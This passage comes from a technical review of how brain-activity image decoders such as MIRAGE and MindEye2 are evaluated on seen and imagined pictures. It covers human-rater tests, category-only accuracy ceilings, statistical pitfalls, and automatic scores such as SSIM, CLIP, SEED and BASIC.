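| Decoder | Overall: seen | Overall: imagined | Simple: seen | Simple: imagined | Complex: seen | Complex: imagined | Words: imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.22 | 78.30 | 80.77 | 73.93 | 87.66 | 83.19 | 77.68 |
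| Brain Diffuser | 80.13 | 73.95 | 71.79 | 68.20 | 88.46 | 82.70 | 71.01 |
| MindEye1 | 84.29 | 73.00 | 79.32 | 71.01 | 89.32 | 82.28 | 65.68 |
| iCNN | 74.52 | 66.15 | 75.85 | 66.81 | 73.19 | 70.04 | 61.60 |
| MindEye2 | 83.05 | 56.96 | 75.54 | 50.21 | 90.56 | 64.83 | 55.74 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.58 | 52.89 | 48.95 | 57.26 | 50.20 | 48.31 | 53.14 |

The figures come from the NSD-Imagery and MIRAGE papers. Both papers report 500 raters, and their accuracies for MindEye1, Brain Diffuser, iCNN and MindEye2 agree to two decimal places. The MIRAGE paper almost certainly reuses the NSD-Imagery ratings for those four decoders, so it doesn't count as an independent replication.

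MindEye2's results change the most between seeing and imagining. Its reconstructions of seen complex pictures are the easiest to identify, but its overall accuracy falls from 83.05% to 56.96% when participants imagine the pictures, and it is at chance for imagined bars and crosses. Kneeland and colleagues suspect that the translator can't predict MindEye2's very large set of image features well from the weaker signals of imagery. Accuracy on seen photographs would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a decoder for imagery.

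The overall columns exaggerate some of the other drops because the figure for imagined pictures includes the words, which tend to have low scores, and the figure for seen pictures doesn't. If we leave out the words and average the simple and complex sets, MindEye1 drops by 7.6 points instead of 11.3, MIRAGE by 5.7 and Brain Diffuser by 4.7. MindEye2 still drops by 25.5 points.

MIRAGE has the highest overall accuracy for imagined items, at 78.30%. Most of its lead comes from words, where it is 6.7 points ahead of the next decoder, and simple shapes, where it is 2.9 points ahead. For complex pictures, which include the surfer, it leads Brain Diffuser by half a point.

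Kneeland and colleagues found Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder at chance throughout, although the original version reached 84.29% on NSD. They tested a later version, on a new scanning session and partly on shapes, and left it out of their further analyses. For seen pictures, MindEye2 also did worse on NSD-Imagery (83.05%) than on NSD's own test set (97.82%). The pictures, distractors and session all differ, so accuracies from different studies shouldn't be ranked together.

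### A decoder that recovers only the category

Suppose a decoder detects that someone is looking at a surfer but recovers nothing else about the picture, so it returns an image of a generic surfer. Raters will still choose this image over a reconstruction of a pizza. Shirakawa and colleagues worked out how high such a decoder can score in automatic identification, and the same reasoning applies to raters.

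Take a large test set with $k$ equally common categories and draw the distractor at random. There are two cases:

- With probability $1/k$, the distractor belongs to the same category as the target. The decoder has recovered nothing that separates two pictures of the same category, so raters are right half the time.
- With probability $1 - 1/k$, it belongs to a different category. Call the raters' accuracy in this case $q$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

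Weighting the two accuracies by their probabilities gives

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

If raters can always tell different categories apart, $q = 1$ and accuracy is 75% with two categories, 90% with five and 95% with ten, even though the decoder recovers nothing about the particular picture beyond its category.

Shirakawa and colleagues found roughly 40 clusters in the captions of NSD's photographs. With 40 equal categories, the formula gives a limit of 98.75%, which is higher than MindEye2's 97.82%. The real clusters are unlikely to be equal in size, which lowers the limit somewhat. Still, a decoder could get close to MindEye2's result by recovering little more than the subject of each photograph.

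For a small test set the formula needs a correction, because a picture can't be its own distractor. Zhang and colleagues show that with $n$ pictures the chance of a same-category distractor is

$$\pi = \frac{n/k - 1}{n - 1},$$

and this replaces $1/k$ in the formula. They use it to show what would happen if the distractors in NSD-Imagery came from all 18 items. A decoder that could tell only whether a recording belonged to a shape, a scene or a word would score up to 85.3%. Kneeland and colleagues took their distractors from the same set as the target, so this decoder would score 50% in their test.

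Within a set, the relevant categories are those of its six items. Kneeland and colleagues don't sort the complex pictures into categories, but they mention doughnuts, a man on a surfboard and an animal with a beak. The artwork, *The Two Sisters*, makes a fourth. No two of these four have the same subject, although a rater might group the surfer with the sisters because both pictures show people. The answer for all six depends on how finely one divides them:

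| How the six pictures divide | Chance of a same-category distractor | Highest accuracy from category alone |
|---|---|---|
| Six different categories | 0 | 100% |
| One pair and four single pictures | 1 in 15 | 96.7% |
| Three pairs | 1 in 5 | 90% |
| Two groups of three | 2 in 5 | 80% |

If all six pictures show different subjects, the distractor never shares the target's category and accuracy equals $q$. The 83% that MIRAGE, Brain Diffuser and MindEye1 reach on imagined scenes is then consistent with a decoder that conveys the subject imperfectly and recovers nothing else. A decoder that makes only one distinction, such as whether people are present, could reach at most 80%, but with only six pictures, a three-point difference is weak evidence against it.

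The simple set has a similar weakness. It consists of four bars and two crosses, so a random distractor is the same type of shape as the target 14 times out of 30. A decoder that could tell a bar from a cross but not one bar from another would score up to 76.7%. MIRAGE scored above this for seen shapes (80.77%) but below it for imagined shapes (73.93%), so the score for imagined shapes doesn't by itself show that the decoder recovered the angle of a bar.

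To test whether a reconstruction shows this particular surfer, researchers would have to give raters a distractor from the same category, such as a reconstruction of another surfer facing the other way. Zhang and colleagues recommend such distractors wherever the stimuli allow them, but NSD-Imagery doesn't allow one here because it includes only one surfer.

### Trials, pictures and participants

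Kneeland's rating tasks collected 18,000 judgements in total, from 500 raters with 36 trials each. The judgements cover only 18 items, and the recordings come from four people, because the researchers used only participants who had completed all of NSD's scanning sessions. More judgements of the same reconstructed surfer would give a more precise estimate of how recognisable it is, but they wouldn't show how well the decoder would do on a horse or with a fifth participant.

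An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose raters make 3,000 judgements, 500 for each of six pictures, and are right 83% of the time. If every judgement counts as an independent observation, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{3000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 84%.

Now suppose the accuracies for the six pictures were 98%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 70% and 58%. Their mean is also 83%, but they have a standard deviation of 15.8 points. If the six pictures are the observations, the standard error is

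$$\frac{15.8}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 6.5$$

percentage points, about nine times as large. With only six values, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from about 66% to almost 100%. Doubling the number of judgements would cut the first standard error from 0.7 to 0.5 points and leave the second nearly unchanged. Only more pictures would reduce it much.

The same applies to participants. If the four people's accuracies were 90%, 86%, 81% and 75% (also invented), the standard error across people would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from about 73% to 93%.

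The right calculation depends on the claim. Researchers who claim only that people can recognise these particular reconstructions need to account only for variation between raters and trials. If they claim that a decoder can reconstruct imagined scenes in general, they must also treat the pictures and participants as samples, ideally in one statistical model with separate terms for raters, pictures and participants.

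Some findings easily survive the stricter calculation. For Shen's imagined shapes, the three participants' real accuracies were 85.6%, 84.4% and 79.5%. These give a standard error of 1.9 points and, with only three people, a wide interval from about 75% to 91%. The whole interval is far above chance. (It still says nothing about shapes other than the 15 they used.)

Small differences between decoders are less reliable. Kneeland and colleagues call MIRAGE the best decoder for every type of stimulus, with p < 0.001. But the note to their accuracy table lists that p-value next to the 50% chance level, which suggests that they tested whether each decoder beats guessing. That is much easier than beating Brain Diffuser, and a lead of half a percentage point on six scenes isn't good evidence that MIRAGE is better. A proper test would compare the two decoders picture by picture and participant by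 participant.

Raters preferred MindEye2's reconstructions to Brain Diffuser's in 53.01% of choices, with a reported p-value of 0.044. Treating all 1,200 trials as independent gives about 0.04, so the reported value was probably calculated in a similar way. Accounting for even mild differences between the four participants, or between raters, could push the p-value above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

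The correlations between viewing and imagery scores have the same problem. Kneeland and colleagues give a sample size of 480 per decoder, which matches 12 pictures times four participants times ten outputs, but the ten outputs from one recording aren't independent tests of the decoder.

### What raters can establish

A well-run rating experiment can show that people recognise a correspondence between the reconstruction and the proxy, even for imagined pictures. Raters who knew nothing about the recordings matched MIRAGE's output to a picture that a participant had only imagined, at a rate well above chance.

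Raters can't tell whether a detail came from the brain recording or the diffusion model. Someone who picks the right surfer because of the spray behind his board may be crediting the decoder with something the diffusion model added. Using a distractor from the same decoder makes both options look equally polished, but the recording may still have supplied only the idea of surfing. The proxy gap affects raters' answers as well as automatic scores.

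Kneeland and colleagues have a good reason for relying on raters anyway. They want decoders to help people who can't speak after a brain injury, and doctors and relatives would have to make sense of the pictures. An image that scores well on a computed measure is useless for this purpose if nobody can recognise what it shows. They regard recognition by untrained observers as a minimum requirement for practical use.

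Recognising an image in a forced choice is much easier than interpreting one at a bedside, though, because a relative wouldn't have the right answer on the screen next to two alternatives. A test closer to bedside use would show raters a single reconstruction and ask them what it depicts. The published accuracies also come from averaging many repetitions by cooperative participants who imagined items chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such figures don't support inferences about single trials or about content that nobody specified.

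What people read in the picture also matters. If they can rely on it only to show that a man is surfing, a decoder that printed those words would be just as useful and wouldn't lead them to trust unreliable details such as his wetsuit. Kneeland and colleagues concede that a decoder of concepts could provide a significant part of the value for communication, but argue that a picture could add how a person visualises the concept, for example which way the surfer is leaning. To test that, raters would have to choose between surfers who lean in different directions.

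## Choosing automatic scores and checking them against raters

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to repeat each time someone changes a decoder, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. Papers that use NSD usually report the same eight. *SEED* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines these scores and measures how well each agrees with human raters. All eight need a target picture, which for the imagined surfer is the memorised photograph.

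### The eight standard scores

Two of the scores work directly on pixels. Pixel correlation lists each picture's pixel values and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists. If the reconstructed surfer is a little too far left, the correlation can drop sharply, even though a person would see the same scene.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in both pictures. For patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

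$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

The $\mu$ terms compare brightness, the $\sigma$ terms compare contrast and pattern, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over patches. SSIM's designers wanted to measure damage from compression or transmission, where the two pictures already line up. Reconstructions rarely line up with their targets, and Park and colleagues note that even small shifts and rotations lower SSIM.

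The other six scores compare features from neural networks that other researchers had already trained on pictures.

| Score | Source of the features | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet(2) | Second layer of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network | Pairwise identification |
| AlexNet(5) | Fifth layer of AlexNet | Pairwise identification |
| Inception | Last pooling layer of InceptionV3, a later object-recognition network | Pairwise identification |
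| CLIP | Output layer of CLIP's image network | Pairwise identification |
| EffNet | EfficientNet, another object-recognition network | Distance, $1 - r$ |
| SwAV | A network that learned from pictures without labels | Distance, $1 - r$ |

Here $r$ is the correlation between the target's features and the reconstruction's, so lower distances are better. Researchers usually call the two pixel scores and the two AlexNet scores "low-level" and the other four "high-level".

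A blurry picture can score well on pixel measures. *MindEye2* reports a pixel correlation of 0.399 and an SSIM of 0.539 for the blurry images its decoder makes as an intermediate step, higher than for the finished output of any decoder in its comparison. But identification accuracy for these blurry images was only 57.2% with CLIP and 52.9% with Inception, where guessing gives 50%. Patches of roughly the right colour in roughly the right place are enough for a good pixel score, while sharp details in the wrong place lower it. Some versions of MindEye2 trained on only 10 or 30 minutes of recordings may have produced similar nonsense images whatever the input, and they also scored well on SSIM.

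### Pairwise identification, step by step

To calculate the CLIP score for the surfer, researchers:

1. run the surfer photograph and every reconstruction in the test set through CLIP and record the features;
2. correlate the photograph's features with those of its own reconstruction;
3. correlate the photograph's features with those of another reconstruction, such as the doughnuts;
4. count a win if the first correlation is higher;
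5. repeat steps 3 and 4 with every other reconstruction as the distractor.

They do the same for each of the $n$ targets and report the overall share of wins:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[r(f(I_i), f(\hat I_i)) > r(f(I_i), f(\hat I_j))\big].$$

Here $I_i$ is a target image, $\hat I_i$ is its reconstruction and $f$ is the network that supplies the features. The bracket is 1 if the target's features correlate more strongly with those of its own reconstruction than with those of another, and 0 if they don't. Suppose the correlation for the surfer photograph is 0.62 with its own reconstruction and 0.35, 0.58 and 0.66 with three others. Its own reconstruction has the higher correlation in two of the three comparisons, so the score is 67%.

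This test is easy when the other pictures show different things, for the reason given with the category formula for human raters, so decoders' scores cluster near the maximum. Kneeland and colleagues report Inception scores between 90.5% and 95.4% on NSD's 1,000 test pictures for five of the six decoders described earlier (all but Takagi and Nishimoto's).

The distractors are also the decoder's own outputs, so each decoder is scored against a different set. For that reason, Park and colleagues consider it inappropriate to compare decoders by these scores. Two decoders could reconstruct the surfer equally well but get different scores for that picture because one reconstructs the other pictures badly.

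Mixing different kinds of pictures in one set can distort the results further. For NSD-Imagery, the distractors for each picture are the reconstructions of the other 11, which include both shapes and scenes. iCNN's CLIP score is 68.0% for imagined shapes but 15.5% for imagined scenes, far below chance. Human raters, who compared shapes only with shapes and scenes only with scenes, were right 66.8% of the time for shapes and 70.0% for scenes.

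One explanation is that CLIP rates iCNN's reconstructions of shapes as more similar to every target, including photographs, than its reconstructions of scenes. In the extreme case, a shape's reconstruction would beat those of all six scenes and half of the five other shapes, scoring 8.5/11 (77%), while a scene's would beat only half of those of the five other scenes, scoring 2.5/11 (23%). The real scores follow the same pattern. Researchers could remove the problem by taking distractors only from the target's own set.

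### Scoring without a target picture

The brain correlation score doesn't need the memorised photograph. It uses an encoding model, which does the reverse of a decoder: it takes a picture and predicts the brain activity that the picture would evoke. Researchers give the reconstruction to the encoding model and correlate the predicted activity with the measured activity in a chosen part of the visual cortex:

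$$\text{brain correlation} = r\big(x, E(\hat I)\big),$$

where $x$ is the recording, $\hat I$ the reconstruction and $E$ the encoding model. Both Kneeland and colleagues and *MindEye2* use an encoding model called GNet. *MindEye2* suggests the score for mental images in particular, because nobody has to know what the person was imagining.

But GNet predicts the response to *seeing* a picture. Even given a perfect copy of the imagined surfer, it would predict the brain activity of someone looking at him. Activity during imagery differs from this in pattern as well as strength, and although a correlation ignores overall strength, the difference in pattern lowers the score. Averaged over shapes and scenes, MIRAGE's score in the visual cortex falls from 0.316 for seen pictures to 0.168 for imagined ones. This drop combines worse reconstructions, noisier recordings and the mismatch between seeing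 and imagining, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

The encoding model also has to make good predictions for reconstructions, which may contain distortions not found in ordinary photographs. A high score means that the picture is compatible with the recording, according to the model, but other pictures may be equally compatible because different pictures can produce nearly the same prediction.

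A decoder could inflate its score by generating many candidate pictures and keeping the one whose predicted activity best matches the recording. Kneeland and colleagues cite two 2023 decoders from their own group that use encoding models to bring reconstructions closer to the measured activity. If researchers evaluated such a decoder with the same encoding model, they would be measuring what it had already maximised. The search might also select odd textures that score well but don't look like anything recognisable.

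Noise causes a subtler problem, because the recording is both the decoder's input and the standard for its output. Suppose random noise in the surfer recording resembles the response to a red patch. The decoder adds a red patch, the encoding model predicts a response to red, and the prediction matches the noisy recording better. Researchers could avoid this by splitting the repetitions, for example by giving the decoder eight of a participant's 16 imagery trials of the surfer and computing the score from the other eight. Scoring with a second encoding model that the decoder had never used would deal with the first problem.

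### How well the scores agree with raters

Park and colleagues asked 22 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how similar in meaning 1,000 NSD photographs were to MindEye2's reconstructions of them. The average rating had a reliability of 0.84, out of a perfect 1. If all 22 people rated every pair, this implies a reliability of only about 0.19 for a single rater, so ratings from only two or three people would have been a poor standard.

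In one pair, a teddy bear was reconstructed as a cat. The reconstruction scored 97.7% on CLIP identification and 94.8% on Inception, but raters' scores placed it 846th out of 1,000. These results conflict a little less than they seem to, because 97.7% is the share of comparisons the reconstruction won, not its rank. MindEye2's average CLIP score is 93.0%, and if a few very bad reconstructions pull that average down, many others must score close to 100%, so 97.7% may be quite ordinary for this decoder. Still, someone who saw only the percentage would conclude that the bear had been reconstructed well.

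To test the scores further, the researchers had ten student volunteers rate 50 reconstructions that a different decoder, Mind-Vis, had made from another set of recordings. The table shows each score's correlation with the average human rating. Object F1, Cap-Sim and SEED are the researchers' own scores.

| Score | MindEye2, 1,000 pairs | Mind-Vis, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.117 | 0.078 |
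| SSIM | 0.112 | −0.103 |
| AlexNet(2) | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| AlexNet(5) | 0.258 | 0.445 |
| Inception | 0.475 | 0.356 |
| CLIP | 0.436 | 0.309 |
| SwAV | 0.576 | 0.498 |
| EffNet | 0.748 | 0.661 |
| Object F1 | 0.708 | 0.431 |
| Cap-Sim | 0.666 | 0.577 |
| SEED | 0.813 | 0.706 |

Of the eight standard scores, EffNet agreed best with raters in both studies, and the two pixel scores were nearly useless. The scores in between ranked less consistently. AlexNet(2) agreed with raters far less than CLIP did for MindEye2 but much more for Mind-Vis, so a score that agrees with raters in one study may not in the next. The raters were judging meaning, so the pixel scores might have done better against ratings of visual resemblance.

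### SEED

SEED is the plain average of three scores:

- **Object F1** compares the objects in the two pictures. A detection program looks for 82 kinds of object in each. Recall is the share of kinds in the target that also appear in the reconstruction, and precision is the share of kinds in the reconstruction that also appear in the target. Object F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2/(1/P + 1/R)$.
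- **Cap-Sim** compares captions. One network writes a caption for each picture, another converts the captions into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the lists.
- **EffNet** is the standard score, as a correlation instead of a distance.

If the photograph contains a person and a surfboard and the reconstruction contains a person and a dog, then precision, recall and Object F1 are all 0.5. The detection program also gives a confidence for each object. The researchers average recall and precision over all confidence thresholds up to the highest confidence in the relevant picture, so a malformed surfer that the program detects with low confidence scores lower than a clear one.

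The three components make different mistakes. When a reconstruction turned sheep into a cow, Object F1 was zero, although raters ranked the pair 230th of 1,000. Another reconstruction turned a man standing on skis into a woman waving while skiing. Cap-Sim ranked that pair 761st because the captions differed, but raters ranked it 107th. EffNet ranked a pair of birds 964th, while raters ranked it 270th, probably because the network assigned the birds to different species. Averaging the scores helps because they seldom all fail on the same pair, though Park and colleagues show an unusual, malformed picture on which all three failed.

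SEED's advantage over EffNet is modest, at 0.813 against 0.748, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.08 for the difference. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the 22 raters, so it shows that the advantage would probably hold with other raters. It doesn't account for variation between pictures or decoders, and the second test had only 50 pictures.

SEED can also miss errors in visual detail. A reconstruction of a generic surfer on a wave would contain the right objects and get nearly the right caption, even if the surfer faced the wrong way. Park and colleagues expect SEED to become less useful once decoders get the meaning right and visual detail matters more. For now, decoders often get the meaning wrong too. The five they tested replaced an important object with another from the same broad group, such as a dog with a cat, in 17.5% to 20.6% of cases, depending on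 the decoder.

### BASIC

*Multigranular Evaluation for Brain Visual Decoding* (Xia and Oztireli, 2026) proposes a more detailed alternative, BASIC, which scores meaning and structure separately.

The meaning score, BASIC-H, compares a description of the reconstruction with a description of the target. A language model that accepts images describes the reconstruction in detail, and a second program extracts the objects (such as "man"), their attributes ("wet") and the relations between them ("standing on"). BASIC-H matches these with the items in the target's description, first by identical words, then by synonyms and then by similarity of meaning. It calculates an F1 score for each type of item and combines the scores with weights of 40% for objects, 40% for attributes and 20% for relations.

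The structure score, BASIC-L, uses a segmentation program to outline regions in both pictures. It measures their overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The score combines the overlap for foreground regions (30%), categories (25%), individual objects (25%) and parts of objects (20%).

| Decoder | BASIC-H | BASIC-L |
|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 35.31 | 11.81 |
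| Brain Diffuser | 39.71 | 16.65 |
| MindEye1 | 44.30 | 17.03 |
| MindEye2 | 44.39 | 22.16 |
| NeuroPictor | 44.21 | 25.88 |
| NeuroVLA | 47.88 | 13.54 |

Separate scores for meaning and structure show differences that a single average would hide. MindEye1 and MindEye2 are level on meaning, but MindEye2 is five points ahead on structure. NeuroVLA has the best meaning score of the 14 decoders tested on NSD but the second-worst structure score.

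Xia and Oztireli argue that the standard scores have become too similar across decoders and that BASIC separates them better. They also show that the ranking changes little with a different language model or prompt. But a score can separate decoders consistently and still put them in the wrong order. The main paper doesn't compare BASIC with human ratings of reconstructions. People only corrected GPT-4o's drafts of the target descriptions. There is also no evidence from raters for the 40/40/20 weights, and the evidence for SEED doesn't apply to BASIC.

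Since a different model, LLaVA, describes the reconstructions, even an exact copy of the target would probably score below 100. This may partly explain why only 18% of the attributes in MindEye2's reconstructions matched one in the target description. Scoring an exact copy would provide a useful reference point.

Xia and Oztireli suggest that BASIC-H can help show which parts of a reconstruction came from the brain and which the generator added. Their example is a decoder that recovers "giraffe" and fills in a savannah when the photograph showed a zoo. BASIC-H lowers the score for the wrong background, but the same guess would have raised the score if the photograph had shown a savannah.

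### When raters and scores disagree about the same decoder

MindEye2's first version of a picture is often distorted. A final step, called refinement, passes it through a standard diffusion model with a caption predicted from the brain recording, then mixes in a little of the blurry intermediate image. In *MindEye2*, raters choosing between the pictures from before and after refinement preferred the refined one 71.94% of the time.

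| Score | Refined | Unrefined |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | **0.322** | 0.278 |
| SSIM | **0.431** | 0.328 |
| AlexNet(2) | **96.1%** | 95.2% |
| AlexNet(5) | 98.6% | **99.0%** |
| Inception | 95.4% | **96.4%** |
| CLIP | 93.0% | **94.5%** |
| EffNet (lower is better) | **0.619** | 0.622 |
| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.344 | **0.343** |
| Brain correlation, visual cortex | 0.373 | **0.384** |

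Three of the four high-level scores and brain correlation are better for the pictures that raters liked less. Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues conclude that the field should examine its standard scores more closely. They suggest that refinement makes a picture look more natural but match the brain activity somewhat less closely.

That would also mean the raters weren't simply right and the scores wrong. Raters tend to reward realism, and the diffusion model makes a picture more realistic without using any new information from the recording. Refining makes sense for researchers who want pictures that people find convincing, but the 71.94% is weaker evidence that the refined pictures are closer to what the participant saw.

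### Ranking five decoders of imagined pictures

NSD-Imagery can be used to check which scores rank decoders in the same order as raters do. The calculation below is this report's own, based on the tables Kneeland and colleagues published for MIRAGE. It is only an illustration, because five decoders are too few to test the scores.

The first column of figures shows human accuracy averaged over imagined shapes and scenes. It excludes single words, which have no automatic scores in those tables.

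| Decoder | Raters | Brain correlation | CLIP | Pixel correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 78.6% | 0.168 | 57.5% | 0.104 | 0.398 |
| MindEye1 | 76.6% | 0.155 | 54.7% | 0.086 | 0.349 |
| Brain Diffuser | 75.5% | 0.141 | 54.1% | 0.064 | 0.401 |
| iCNN | 68.4% | 0.081 | 41.7% | 0.108 | 0.340 |
| MindEye2 | 57.5% | 0.061 | 50.8% | 0.036 | 0.414 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If $d$ is the difference between a decoder's two ranks and $n$ is the number of decoders,

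$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For pixel correlation, iCNN comes first instead of fourth, which moves MIRAGE, MindEye1 and Brain Diffuser down one place each. The squared differences add up to $9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12$, so $\rho = 1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. The same calculation for every score, and for the pictures participants were looking at, gives:

| Score | Imagined | Seen |
|---|---|---|
| Brain correlation, visual cortex | 1.0 | −0.1 |
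| AlexNet(2) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| AlexNet(5) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| CLIP | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| EffNet | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Inception | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| SwAV | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SSIM | −0.3 | 0.1 |

(For EffNet and SwAV, the lowest distance counts as first place.)

For imagined pictures, brain correlation ranks the five decoders in the same order as the raters do. Five decoders can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random order would match the raters' 1 time in 120. With nine scores, though, the chance that at least one matches by luck could be as high as 7.5%. The top three decoders also have similar rater and brain correlation scores, so a repeat of the experiment could easily swap two of them.

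For seen pictures, brain correlation and human accuracy no longer agree. iCNN has the highest brain correlation of the five and the lowest human accuracy, so the agreement in the first column does not justify relying on brain correlation in the second. iCNN is strongest in early visual cortex, which responds to edges and layout, so it may reproduce these well without producing a picture that people recognise.

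CLIP's rank correlation of 0.9 also drops when shapes and scenes are calculated separately, to 0.2 for imagined shapes and 0.6 for imagined scenes, while brain correlation stays at 1.0 and 0.9. SSIM's −0.3 depends on the value used for MindEye2. The main table in the MIRAGE paper gives MindEye2 an SSIM of 0.414, but the paper's separate figures for shapes and scenes average 0.340. With the lower value, SSIM's rank correlation rises to 0.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that one table used refined pictures and the other unrefined ones, since refinement raises SSIM so much.

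EffNet is the only score at 0.8 or above in both columns, and it was also the best of the standard eight in Park's much larger comparison. It is therefore a sensible first choice when a target picture exists, though Kneeland and colleagues warn that automatic scores are volatile on a dataset this small.

### Scoring a picture with the features that made it

An automatic score can also mislead if the decoder used the same features to build the picture. iCNN's generator, for example, adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from the brain:

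$$\hat I = \arg\min_I L\big(f(I), \hat y\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted list of features, $f(I)$ the features of the picture and $L$ the mismatch between them. If the adjustment works, $f(\hat I)$ is almost the same as $\hat y$. Pairwise identification with $f$ then measures how well the translator predicted the features. It would give nearly the same answer if the researchers skipped the picture and compared $\hat y$ with the target directly. The score is a fair measure of the translator, but it isn't evidence about what the picture looks like. Researchers call this circular scoring.

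The clearest demonstration comes from a dispute over imagined pictures. In *Mental Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity* (2024), Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima say their method successfully reconstructs both seen and imagined images. They tested it on the imagery recordings of Shen and colleagues. The method extends iCNN mainly by adding CLIP features to those the picture has to match and by adding random noise to the adjustments, aiming to sample from the pictures compatible with the recording.

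Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the method using its public code. They reconstructed ten imagined photographs from the predicted CLIP features alone, without the features that carry most of the visual detail. The results looked very different from the targets, yet pairwise identification accuracy was still about 75% with CLIP features. With pixel correlation, it was near chance.

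A low pixel correlation doesn't prove that a picture is unrecognisable, because the correlation was also near chance for Shen's imagined shapes, which raters could recognise. The reanalysis still shows that pictures can get a CLIP score of 75% while looking nothing like their targets.

MIRAGE has a milder form of the same problem. Its generator uses features from a CLIP network, and MIRAGE picks among 16 candidate images using features from another layer of that network. The standard CLIP score also uses this network. iCNN doesn't use CLIP, and on NSD's test pictures its CLIP score is 74.5%, compared with 90.9% to 93.0% for the four decoders that do. On the Inception score, iCNN is level with two of them. Its CLIP score may be low only because CLIP works poorly on its distorted pictures, but a fair comparison should include scores from networks that none of the decoders used.

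### The dispute over Koide-Majima's results

Shirakawa and colleagues also argue that the 2024 paper reported its results selectively. Its main figures show reconstructions from only one of the three participants, and those from the other two, which are in the supplement, look noticeably worse. When Shirakawa's team ran the public code on targets that the paper hadn't shown, the results were poorer even for the featured participant. The program produces a different picture each time it runs, and the team couldn't consistently match the quality of the published examples. They raise the possibility that the published pictures were the best of several attempts, but they can't confirm this.

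They then tested whether the two additions improved the pictures. They produced four versions, with and without the CLIP features and with and without the noise, and used independent measures to find which was closest to each target. No version was consistently the closest. The noise stage changed pixel values by an average of 4.9 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hardly visible.

Shirakawa's group had a stake in the outcome, because its senior member, Yukiyasu Kamitani, helped create iCNN, the method that Koide-Majima and colleagues said they had improved on. Kei Majima, who co-wrote the disputed paper, also helped create iCNN. Shirakawa's group has published its code, so others can check the reanalysis, but the exact pictures will vary because the group couldn't fully control the randomness either.

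The original authors' undated *FAQ (English)*, on their project site, reports that identification was 75.3% accurate with their method and 50.3% with Shen's. They scored each method with the similarity measure it was based on, "for a fair comparison". This treats the two methods alike, but it makes both scores circular and bases them on different features. The 25-point gap could then reflect how well each set of features can be predicted from the brain, even if both methods' pictures resemble their targets equally well.

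Shirakawa and colleagues contrast the low figure for Shen's method with the accuracy of over 80% that Shen's raters achieved for imagined pictures. That comparison is also unfair because the raters judged shapes. Koide-Majima and colleagues left shapes out because they are easy to distinguish from photographs.

The *FAQ* maintains that the authors reproduced Shen's method faithfully, with the official code and predicted features. It says they didn't use raters because results depend on who the raters are, and because none of the five peer reviewers asked for a rating experiment, though the authors had prepared one. Neither the *FAQ* nor the project page mentions the reanalysis, and the three authors don't appear to have published a direct reply to it.

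A rating experiment could settle much of the argument. Raters would see the reconstructions of all ten photographs from all three participants and both methods, with each reconstruction shown beside a distractor from the same method and participant. To rule out selection, the researchers would fix the number of runs in advance and include every picture the programs produced.

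## Testing whether the image depends on the brain recording

A reconstruction of the surfer can do well with raters and on automatic scores even if the brain recording contributed very little to it. To measure the recording's contribution, researchers have to change the recording and see how much the picture changes.

### How a picture forms without a signal

If the surfer recording contained only noise, the translator would still produce a full list of features, because it multiplies whatever voxel values it gets by its trained weights. A translator trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, like MIRAGE's, would mostly predict features close to the average of its training pictures. The diffusion model would turn these into a sharp, plausible photograph of something common.

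Before diffusion models, people had a fairly good reason to trust a realistic reconstruction. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule. Let $R$ mean that a reconstruction looks realistic and $T$ that it truthfully shows what the person saw. Then

$$P(T \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(R)}.$$

With older generators, inaccurate reconstructions hardly ever looked realistic. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 reconstructions are accurate, and that 90% of the accurate ones and 1% of the other 900 look realistic. Then 90 of the 99 realistic reconstructions, or 91%, are accurate. A diffusion model makes nearly every reconstruction look realistic. If 95% of both the accurate and the inaccurate ones do, only 10% of the realistic reconstructions are accurate, the same share as among all 1,000.

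### Convincing pictures from shuffled activity

In their paper, Takagi and Nishimoto used their decoder to generate five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it, as measured by several object-recognition networks. Shirakawa and colleagues tested the same decoder and selection method on brain data that held no information about the photograph.

NSD's test data form a table with one row per photograph and one column per voxel. The team shuffled the values within each column separately. Each voxel kept the same set of values, but each row now mixed responses to many different photographs.

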